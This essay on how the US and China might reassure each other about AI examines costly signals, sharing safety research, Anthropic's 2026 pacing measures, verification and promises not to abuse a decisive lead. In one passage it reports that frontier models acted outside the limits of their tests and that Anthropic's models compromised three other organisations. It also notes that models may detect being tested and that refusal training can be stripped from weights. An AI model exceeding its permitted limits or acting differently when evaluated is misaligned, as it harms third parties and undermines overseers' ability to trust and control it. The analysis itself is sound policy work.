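The two governments have not yet said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Until the governments settle these points and use the channel, its existence reveals little about their intentions.

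### When a reassuring step alarms the rival

A promise not to use a weapon can suggest that the weapon exists. Suppose Beijing sees a 10 per cent chance that the United States has AI capable of disabling China's nuclear command system, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use that AI if it had it. Beijing therefore puts the risk of an attack at 5 per cent. Washington then promises never to carry one out. Beijing partly believes the promise and lowers the chance of use to 40 per cent. But it also wonders why Washington raised the subject, and increases the chance that the AI exists to 30 per cent. Its estimate of the risk is now 12 per cent.

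The same promise would be safer if Beijing were already 90 per cent sure that the capability existed. The danger would start at 45 per cent and fall to 40, even if the promise removed all remaining doubt. A state should therefore be most careful about promising restraint when its rival has not yet thought of the threat.

These beliefs matter even if the capability is imaginary. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

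Openness can go wrong in a similar way. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states do not know what their rivals' AI can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Disclosure would calm a rival that had imagined something worse, but a rival that had underestimated the other side would learn that it was further behind than it thought. Even an exchange about safety testing carries this risk, because a state may have to reveal that its model has dangerous cyber skills to prove that it can test for them.

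Inspection also gives a rival information it could use in an attack, such as where the most important machines are and how the owner protects them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, lists concealing and hardening AI facilities among the ways to discourage a preventive strike. A state that did this would be harder to attack but also harder to inspect, which might make its rival suspicious.

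A friendly step can lose its effect if the same government does something hostile at the same time. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The restrictions cost American companies sales, while the talk of joint guardrails cost almost nothing, so under the theory of costly signals a Chinese official would take the restrictions more seriously. Osgood's rule that a government should prevent stray hostile acts was meant to avoid this problem.

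Even a substantial concession can arouse suspicion. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the American company Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. Nvidia denied having built any.

CSET recommends rehearsing signals in war games and in talks with competitors, so that each side learns how the other might interpret them. The new dialogue would be a good place for this. American officials could ask how China would interpret a promise not to interfere with its nuclear command system, though asking might lead Beijing to think that the United States could attack that system.

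## Does sharing AI safety research reassure a rival?

Sharing AI safety research usually does little to reassure a rival, because even a greedy state gains when other countries' AI is less likely to cause a disaster. For the same reason, sharing may be worthwhile even if it doesn't reassure the rival. People who favour such cooperation often cite the Cold War, when the United States helped the Soviet Union keep control of its nuclear weapons.

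### How the United States shared a nuclear lock

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many warheads with its NATO allies. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the United States wanted the locks to stop "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a deranged soldier firing one. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

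The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons, so it shared basic PAL designs with Moscow in the early 1960s, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Both governments wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

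The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this case in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), along with later American dealings with Russia and China. He found that the complexity of the technology mattered a great deal. One side can describe a simple lock to the other, but sharing a more advanced device requires engineers from both sides to work together, and each side risks exposing sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his conclusion that transfers of complex technology need close technical cooperation and a lot of trust.

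The closest cooperation came after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States paid for equipment to help Russia move and guard its warheads, and the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material. Western governments also paid for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began contacts in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Russia received the most help when Washington no longer saw it as an enemy, so trust seems to have made the sharing possible, and there is less evidence that sharing created trust.

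Civil nuclear cooperation with China lasted longer. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn from the United States. China learned enough to become a competitor. Yanliang Pan illustrates a history of this cooperation with the Haiyang power plant in Shandong, where American-designed AP1000 reactors stand beside a Chinese version that was under construction in 2024.

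### What each kind of safety work gives away

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in sharing AI safety research with a rival. Sharing might make everyone's models more capable, help the rival's models more than the sender's, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and common protocols than on evaluations or shared infrastructure.

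The same risks vary a good deal within each field, so a state could share some of the work and keep the rest:

| Kind of work | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Testing software, and ways to make results reliable | Techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities |
| Incident reports | A common definition and format, and failures already fixed | Flaws that an attacker could still use |
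| Interpretability tools | General methods for studying how a model works inside | Findings that show how to improve a model or disable its safeguards |
| Alignment training | Broad principles and results from small models | Methods that also make leading models more useful |
| Safeguards against misuse | Designs for filters and monitoring | Exact filter rules, which show what to look for and how to avoid detection |
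| Security of model weights | Standards, and ways to certify that a company meets them | A company's actual defences and their weak points |

Sharing methods for evaluating AI models can also help a rival make its own models more capable. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers try to get the best performance they can from it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A rival that received a better technique like this would have a better model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, treats some tests of dangerous capabilities as a common interest but warns that methods for drawing out more of those capabilities could be sensitive.

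Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, is harder to divide into safety and capability work. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models less likely to produce harmful text but also much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times larger that lacked this training.

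RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation altogether and instead discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting. This protects the American lead but rules out much of the work that would make Chinese models safer.

### Why useful research is a weak signal

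Moscow could learn almost nothing about American aims from a PAL design, because even a United States that hoped to dominate the Soviet Union would not have wanted a Soviet officer to launch a missile without orders. Sharing most AI safety research has the same weakness as a signal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting knowledge because this often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". That is a good reason to share, but a greedy state would have the same reason.

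The earlier example of a costly gesture shows how a mutual benefit weakens the signal. The greedy sender in that example valued trust at 8. Suppose sharing a safety method also benefits this sender by 3, because accidents become less likely. It will now share the method unless it expects to lose more than 11 by strengthening its rival, whereas without the safety benefit it would have refused if it expected to lose more than 8.

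A state could send a clearer signal by sharing something that a greedy state would badly want to keep to itself, such as the training methods behind its lead. But its rival would then have better models, and the sender cannot be sure that the rival is security-seeking either.

Helping a rival protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may reveal more about a state's intentions, because a state that planned to steal its rival's models would prefer them to be poorly guarded. But the rival may suspect the helper of keeping secret access. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the present talks as taking place amid accusations of AI theft, which would make any such offer awkward. The help would also matter less to the many Chinese developers that publish their weights.

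Joint research on verification has a similar advantage, since it could produce the tools that later catch a greedy state cheating. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping arms control agreements to progress. They warn that a partner in AI research could hide a flaw in the tools and use it to fake compliance, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Even if the research is honest, it doesn't commit a state to accepting inspections, so a greedy state could join the project and refuse them later.

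### Fewer accidents, whatever the rival thinks

Sharing safety research can benefit the sender even if it does not reassure the rival, so reassurance may be the wrong test. Suppose a safety method would cut the yearly chance of a disaster at a rival's AI company from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the disaster would do the sender 100 units of harm. Sharing the method then spares the sender an expected 1 unit of harm a year. If the method also improves the rival's models, and this does the sender 0.5 units of harm a year, the sender still gains by sharing it. The calculation is the same whether or not the rival is security-seeking.

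In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States has a security interest in safety cooperation even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down, because an AI-enabled cyber incident could spread through software and supply chains that both countries use. Recent events support their argument. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that acted outside the intended limits of their tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations.

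But safer technology can lead its owner to take more risks. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies because he worried about the weapons' security, and according to the National Security Archive, the halt lasted until plans for PALs were under way. The locks made each weapon safer and removed an objection to sending out more of them. In the example above, a rival that used the new method to run twice as many AI agents would bring the chance of disaster back to 2 per cent. The sender would have strengthened its rival and gained no safety. How often this would happen in AI is unknown, but the risk is greatest for methods that solve a problem that was delaying a product.

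Sharing research also creates working contacts. RAND argues from the PAL case that past engagement between experts can be critical to later cooperation. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on defence against nuclear terrorism. The programme built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists.

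These contacts can survive a political quarrel even when they don't prevent it. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. If the governments want to resume cooperation, they will at least know which experts to contact.

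Washington also has an intelligence motive for holding AI safety talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese scientists who read such remarks may reasonably wonder whether their American colleagues want to prevent accidents or collect intelligence.

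### Who is sharing now

Scientists and companies have gone further than their governments. Singapore hosted meetings on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second. Contributors to its report came from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The steering committee included the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab.

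They agreed on research priorities such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and hardware that would let states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. The report does not commit them to joint projects. By Bucknall and colleagues' definitions, this is coordination, in which each party pursues a common goal separately, rather than collaboration.

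The meeting is also weak evidence of what either government wants. The contributors include staff from British, Japanese and South Korean government AI institutes and from a think tank under China's industry ministry, but the list includes no American government body. Beijing might therefore read the report as the view of some American companies and academics.

Other exchanges take place through published work. In 2017, Chinese researchers became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. The Shanghai AI Lab's risk evaluations have also moved closer to American and British ones, according to a finding cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which adds that Chinese developers had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities.

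Companies are more reluctant to open their models to each other, even within one country. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A similar arrangement between an American and a Chinese company would face the same commercial worries and stricter laws.

American researchers who work with a foreign partner may have to check sanctions lists and the Commerce Control List of technologies that need permission for export. Published research is generally exempt, so an OpenAI scientist can discuss a paper with a colleague from Huawei, which has been under American export restrictions since 2019. Unpublished technical details may not be exempt. In China, the Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad, and a 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to documents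 and data that bear on national security. A Chinese engineer could struggle to tell whether either law covers a report on a serious AI failure.

Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may suspect a cartel when rival companies share plans or agree to delay a product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that collaboration would give each company a stake in the others' safety. An exemption limited to safety work would help, but regulators in both countries would have to recognise it.

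### Technology in return for restraint

A state could also make its help conditional. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. American law also sets conditions on individual deals. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a country that receives American nuclear technology must accept international safeguards and may not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent.

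*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a somewhat similar staged plan for AI. The United States and China would begin by monitoring AI developments and exchanging information. They and other countries would then make commitments about safety and development while investing in shared research facilities. A formal agreement would come last.

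In such a deal, the recipient reveals more about itself by accepting the limits than the supplier does by providing the technology, unless the recipient expects to evade them. India promised to use a Canadian-supplied research reactor only for peaceful purposes, then used plutonium from it in a 1974 nuclear test and called the explosion peaceful.

Sharing safety research gives the sender little leverage over a rival. If sharing a method makes the sender safer, the sender has little reason to withhold it, and the rival knows this. Withholding it would leave the rival's models more dangerous. The sender also can't take a method back once the rival has learned it, whereas a supplier of reactor fuel can stop deliveries. Providing ongoing access to advanced chips or cloud computing would give the sender more leverage, but it would also directly increase the rival's power.

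The nuclear bargain was also mainly between states that had the technology and states that lacked it, whereas China has strong models of its own. The 2026 Singapore report puts openly released models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and many of the best of these are Chinese. Beijing would probably want much more than safety tools in exchange for capping its computing power. The offer might appeal more to countries without leading AI companies, but some critics object that an arrangement run by a club of advanced states would entrench inequality, as they say the nuclear bargain did.

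## Can a step be safe to take and still convincing?

A step can be both safe and convincing if the rival can check it closely, or if it gives up something that only an aggressor needs. Otherwise a state usually has to choose between safety and credibility. A step it can quickly reverse carries little risk, but a greedy state could take the same step just as safely to look harmless, so the rival has little reason to be convinced. An irreversible step is more convincing, but it leaves the state vulnerable if the rival then races ahead.

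### When can a state prove its motives without weakening itself?

Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) examines how states try to prove peaceful motives by changing their military forces, which often makes a peaceful state more vulnerable. Jervis and Glaser had expected this problem to be mildest when offensive and defensive weapons look different and defence has the advantage. Montgomery agreed about the difference in weapons but not about the advantage of defence.

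Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. When defence has a clear advantage, even greedy states have reason to buy defences, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. Giving up some offensive weapons also reveals little, because those weapons probably wouldn't have won a war anyway. A peaceful state then has to make a very large concession to stand out. When offence has the advantage, even a small concession may be dangerous.

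In one of Montgomery's cases, Khrushchev could safely cut troops because he had missiles, but American officials found the cuts unconvincing for the same reason. Montgomery's argument is about weapons, however, and states can give up other things. Sadat, for example, recognised Israel but kept his army in place.

AI does not clearly meet either of Montgomery's conditions, so a state that wants to reassure a rival about AI will probably have to accept some risk. It then needs to know how much evidence taking that risk will give the rival.

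### Why five small steps may not equal one large one

The receiver in the earlier example starts with a *p* of 0.4 and will cooperate only once *p* reaches 0.6. In odds, 0.4 is 2 to 3 and 0.6 is 3 to 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely a security-seeking state is to take the step than a greedy one. The strength needed is therefore 3/2 divided by 2/3, or 2.25.

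A cautious state might prefer several small steps, each with a strength of 1.2. If the steps are independent, four of them have a combined strength of 2.07, which raises *p* to 0.58. Five have a combined strength of 2.49 and raise *p* to 0.62, which is enough.

Independence is a demanding assumption. Picture 100 possible senders, 40 of them security-seeking and 60 greedy, and suppose that all the security-seeking ones take every step. A strength of 1.2 means that 50 of the 60 greedy senders take the first step too. If the steps are independent, another sixth of the remaining greedy senders drop out each time, and only 24 are left after five steps. But a greedy state that is waiting for a larger prize will take all five. The result depends on how many greedy states are that patient:

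| Greedy senders, out of 60, that would take every step | *p* after one step | *p* after five steps | Highest *p* that more such steps could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.62 | Close to 1 |
| 30 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If 30 greedy senders are patient, no number of small steps will bring *p* to 0.6. The receiver needs to see at least one step that a patient greedy state would refuse to take. Gorbachev took such a step when he let Eastern Europe go.

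Asking for one more small step each time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a greedy state loses 1 with each step and values the receiver's trust at 8. If it knew from the start that it would have to take nine steps, it would not begin. But if the receiver keeps asking for one more, the greedy state will keep agreeing, because it cannot recover what it has already lost and the next step always loses it only 1. Patell and Guest expect patience to be a serious problem in AI, because the gains from a decisive strategic advantage might be large enough for an aggressive state to wait until it had one.

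### Which AI steps are hard to undo?

The steps below run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The times are rough judgements.

| Step | Time needed to undo it | What a rival could observe from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model's release | A day | The missing product, but not whether the developer is using the model itself |
| Pause a training run | Days | Perhaps a fall in electricity use, unless the chips take on other work |
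| Admit evaluators | Days to send them away, though they keep what they have learned | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |
| Cap compute | Days if spare chips stand idle, months if the state has to buy more | Chip purchases, construction and electricity use |
| Dismantle capacity | A year or more | The removal of chips and power equipment, especially if inspectors attend |

The steps that take longest to undo are usually also the easiest to see, because they involve buildings and machines. Admitting evaluators is an exception. A company can send them away quickly, but while on site they can see things that satellite images can't show.

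Delaying a release is the weakest of these steps and may backfire. A rival government worries more about what the other state can do than about what a company sells. If a company finishes a powerful model and keeps it private, the rival cannot buy or study it, but the company and perhaps its government can use it.

A state can also adjust how reversible a step is. Steps that are harder to reverse are more convincing but also more dangerous to take. For example, a state that caps its compute could switch off its surplus chips, which it could undo in hours. It could instead store them under seal in a third country, which would take weeks to undo, or destroy them, which it could undo only by buying replacements.

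### Anthropic's measures of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called it the key step for making promises about pacing verifiable, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

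More measures followed on 30 November, with Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

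Amodei presented these measures as a demonstration of the principles he wants American law to adopt, not as a message to Beijing. They are still a useful test of the tradeoff because a leading developer has taken them and forecasters have estimated their effects.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during those six weeks and can start the training run in January with better methods.

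The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was accelerating its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

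Amodei called the six-week delay substantial. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he argued that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay could well matter to Anthropic's position against OpenAI or Google. But a rival government would care more about capability, and 3 days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead.

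Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

A company that cared only about profit might have taken the same steps. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, although other news may have contributed. Amodei also writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term harm to itself, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances outsiders may not notice. An observer in Beijing would find its motives even harder to judge.

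All three measures are also easy to reverse. The pretraining delay ends in January unless Anthropic extends it, the wait is an experiment, and the company invited the evaluators voluntarily. This makes them safe for Anthropic but weak evidence that it would hold back when more was at stake.

### Why a company's restraint is weak evidence about its government

Even an irreversible sacrifice by Anthropic would not have been a sacrifice by the United States government. If the company would have delayed its training run as readily under a greedy administration as under a security-seeking one, a Chinese official who started with a *p* of 0.4 should stay at 0.4. If there was instead a 10 per cent chance that a greedy administration would have forced the company to go ahead, the delay raises *p* only to 0.43.

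The American government has shown that it can restrain AI companies when it wants to. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public, but by Parekh's account neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea. A Chinese official could reasonably give more weight to Washington's inaction than to one company's delay.

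A single company's delay may also leave its country as capable as before. If another American developer is four weeks behind Anthropic and keeps going, a six-week delay by Anthropic sets the American frontier back by four weeks at most. If the two companies are level, the delay does not set the frontier back at all.

The evidence would be stronger if the government imposed the restraint. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Such a law would cover Anthropic's competitors too, and a rival would notice if Congress repealed it. But Amodei also wants to keep export controls on China and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so a rival could read his proposals as a more careful way of staying ahead.

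### How verification helps

Verification eases the tradeoff because it shortens how long either side could cheat unnoticed. Suppose state A takes a step that takes 12 weeks to undo, and each side needs 8 weeks to notice what the other is doing. If A secretly starts to undo the step, B gets only 4 weeks' warning. If B starts racing instead, A needs 8 weeks to notice and another 12 to undo the step, so it is at a disadvantage for 20 weeks.

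Now suppose better monitoring lets each side notice within 2 weeks. B's warning grows to 10 weeks, and A's period of disadvantage falls to 14. With the same monitoring, A could instead choose a safer step that takes only 6 weeks to undo. B would still get 4 weeks' warning, but A would be at a disadvantage for only 8 weeks. A gets this protection only if it can monitor B as well.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to turn inside access into evidence that outsiders can use. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove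 confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. The company refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

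Beijing could hardly expect better terms than a British committee. Confidential disclosure to Beijing would not solve the problem either, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same.

A company can also choose who checks it. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In its December letter, the company said it valued its continuing work with the UK's AI Security Institute.

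Narrower questions are easier to answer without revealing secrets. An evaluator could confirm that pretraining did not begin before January, or that nobody used a new model for capabilities research in its first 14 days, without disclosing anything about how the model works. The rival would still have to trust the evaluator, and METR is an American organisation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of frontier companies, says the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

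### Steps that depend on a reply

A state can also limit its risk by making a step depend on what its rival does. The safest version is an offer to cap computing power if the rival does the same. The offer doesn't restrict the state until the rival accepts, so a greedy state could make it too. The rival learns whether the offer was sincere only after accepting it and putting itself at risk.

A bolder version is to act first for a fixed period and continue only if the rival responds, much as Gorbachev did with his nuclear test moratorium. If a state loses 1 unit for each month it pauses AI development, a three-month pause limits the loss to 3. A greedy state that values trust at 8 would accept that loss too, so the first pause is weak evidence of good intentions. It can still be useful, because if the rival responds, the two sides can try a longer pause with more at stake.

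Lifland recommends that the United States take the much riskier step of pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A pause like this would be more convincing than Anthropic's delay because it would stop the research too. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

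The danger of pausing depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the talks. If the United States pauses with a 6-month lead and China keeps developing AI through 9 months of failed talks, the United States ends up 3 months behind. With a 12-month lead, it would still be 3 months ahead. Announcing a 4-month limit on the pause would protect some of the lead in either case, but a greedy China could wait for the pause to end.

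The condition for resuming also has to be clear. If the test is whether China "seems determined to race", Washington would decide whether it had been met, and a greedy United States could use the condition as an excuse. A test such as whether China has started a training run above a stated size would be harder to abuse. But it would work only if the United States could detect the run and prove to others that it had happened.

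### Giving up attack and keeping defence

A state could also reduce the risk by giving up offensive uses of AI and keeping defensive ones. This is difficult when the same model can find software flaws for either purpose, but the state could keep the model and give up some of the flaws it finds. For example, if its AI finds a serious flaw in software that both countries use, the state could report the flaw to the software's maker so that everyone can repair it, instead of keeping it secret for a future attack.

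Once a state reports the flaw to the maker, it cannot take the report back, and the rival's engineers can confirm that the flaw was real. A greedy state loses a possible weapon by reporting it, while a security-seeking state loses much less and makes its own networks safer.

A greedy state could still report the flaws it needs least and keep the most useful ones. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, the state also gives up less with each report, so each report is weaker evidence.

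Montgomery's point about the balance between attack and defence applies here too. If defenders can repair flaws much faster than attackers can use them, a secret stock of flaws is worth little, so giving it up proves little. If attackers have a large advantage, even a security-seeking state may want to keep its stock to deter an attack. Reporting flaws is most useful as reassurance between these extremes, where the flaws are still useful to an aggressor but a peaceful state can safely give them up.

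## Can a state promise not to abuse a decisive AI lead?

A state can promise not to abuse a decisive AI lead, but it does not yet have a reliable way to bind a future government that wants to dominate its rivals. The promise could still help prevent a war, because a rival that doubts whether a decisive lead is possible may need only a little reassurance.

Giving up a particular weapon, such as a stock of software flaws, does little to reassure a rival that expects the United States to gain far greater powers later. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could make such a rival believe a promise not to threaten its survival. They argue that reassuring the rival would be in America's own interest rather than a favour to its adversaries, because the preventive war they hope to avoid would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

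### Why a decisive lead makes promises harder to believe

The United States would be much stronger when it had to keep its promise than when it made it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. For example, the United States might leave a deposit worth 5 per cent of its yearly output as security for its good behaviour. If AI then made the American economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only 0.5 per cent of yearly output. America's past conduct would also be a poor guide, because other states could punish the country at the time.

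They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. The earlier objection that leaders and their aims change is stronger here, because a leader who once wanted only safety may want more when dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival cannot judge from past conduct how a leader would use it, and may assume the worst.

### Which costs would restrain a dominant state?

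In their appendices, Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. The United States sends a costly signal of restraint, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive lead and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival.

In a version of the game with invented numbers, each side loses 20 in a war and gets 0 from peace. If the United States dominates, the rival loses 100, while the United States gains 50 if it is greedy and nothing if it is security-seeking. The rival therefore goes to war if it puts the risk of domination above 20 per cent, which is its loss from war divided by its loss from domination.

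The table applies Quek's four kinds of cost to a greedy United States that already has its lead, with *m* as the size of the cost:

| Kind of cost | Payoff from dominating the rival | Payoff from keeping the promise | Cost needed to restrain a greedy state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 50 − *m* | −*m* | No cost is enough |
| Installment | 50 − *m* | −*m* | No cost is enough |
| Tied hands | 50 − *m* | 0 | At least 50 |
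| Reducible | 50 − *m* | 0 | At least 50 |

Sunk and installment costs do not make the promise credible because the United States incurs them whether it uses its lead to dominate or shows restraint. Its payoff from domination therefore always remains 50 higher than its payoff from restraint.

These sacrifices also can't show which type the United States is, for the same reason that a gesture involving a large sacrifice can fail. A greedy state would accept a loss of up to 70 to be trusted, because it would avoid a loss of 20 and later gain 50, while a security-seeking state would accept a loss of only up to 20. As before, a sacrifice that hurt a greedy state much more than a security-seeking one could still distinguish the two.

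Tied hands and reducible costs can work because the United States loses *m* only if it breaks its promise. If *m* is at least 50, both types make the promise and keep it, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces, even though the promise doesn't reveal this.

The power shift problem makes it hard to set a large enough penalty, and audience costs alone are unlikely to provide one. Patell and Guest therefore prefer reducible costs, which put something material at stake.

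They model the type shift problem by adding a chance that a security-seeking government turns greedy before it gains its lead. In the example, the rival goes to war if this chance is above 20 per cent. A 5 per cent chance each year would add up to about 23 per cent over five years. But a change of government matters in this game only if the new leaders value domination at more than the penalty. A large enough penalty would restrain them too, so solving the power shift problem would largely solve the type shift problem.

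### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could begin soon. They doubt any one measure would be enough, but think a combination might be.

One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A model trained to follow such a document would be more likely to refuse to help destroy another country's independence. The United States already accepted the principle of respect for sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China.

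The weakness is that developers cannot yet make models follow a specification reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The Pentagon could remove the restriction from its own copy. To make this harder, Patell and Guest suggest that the government set public procedures for changing the specification, limit access to unrestricted models and audit their use.

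The AI weapons most worrying to a rival would probably belong to special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. The Secretary of Defense can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so only a few members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees learn about them. Patell and Guest suggest banning these waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression, but a rival still could not see inside the programmes.

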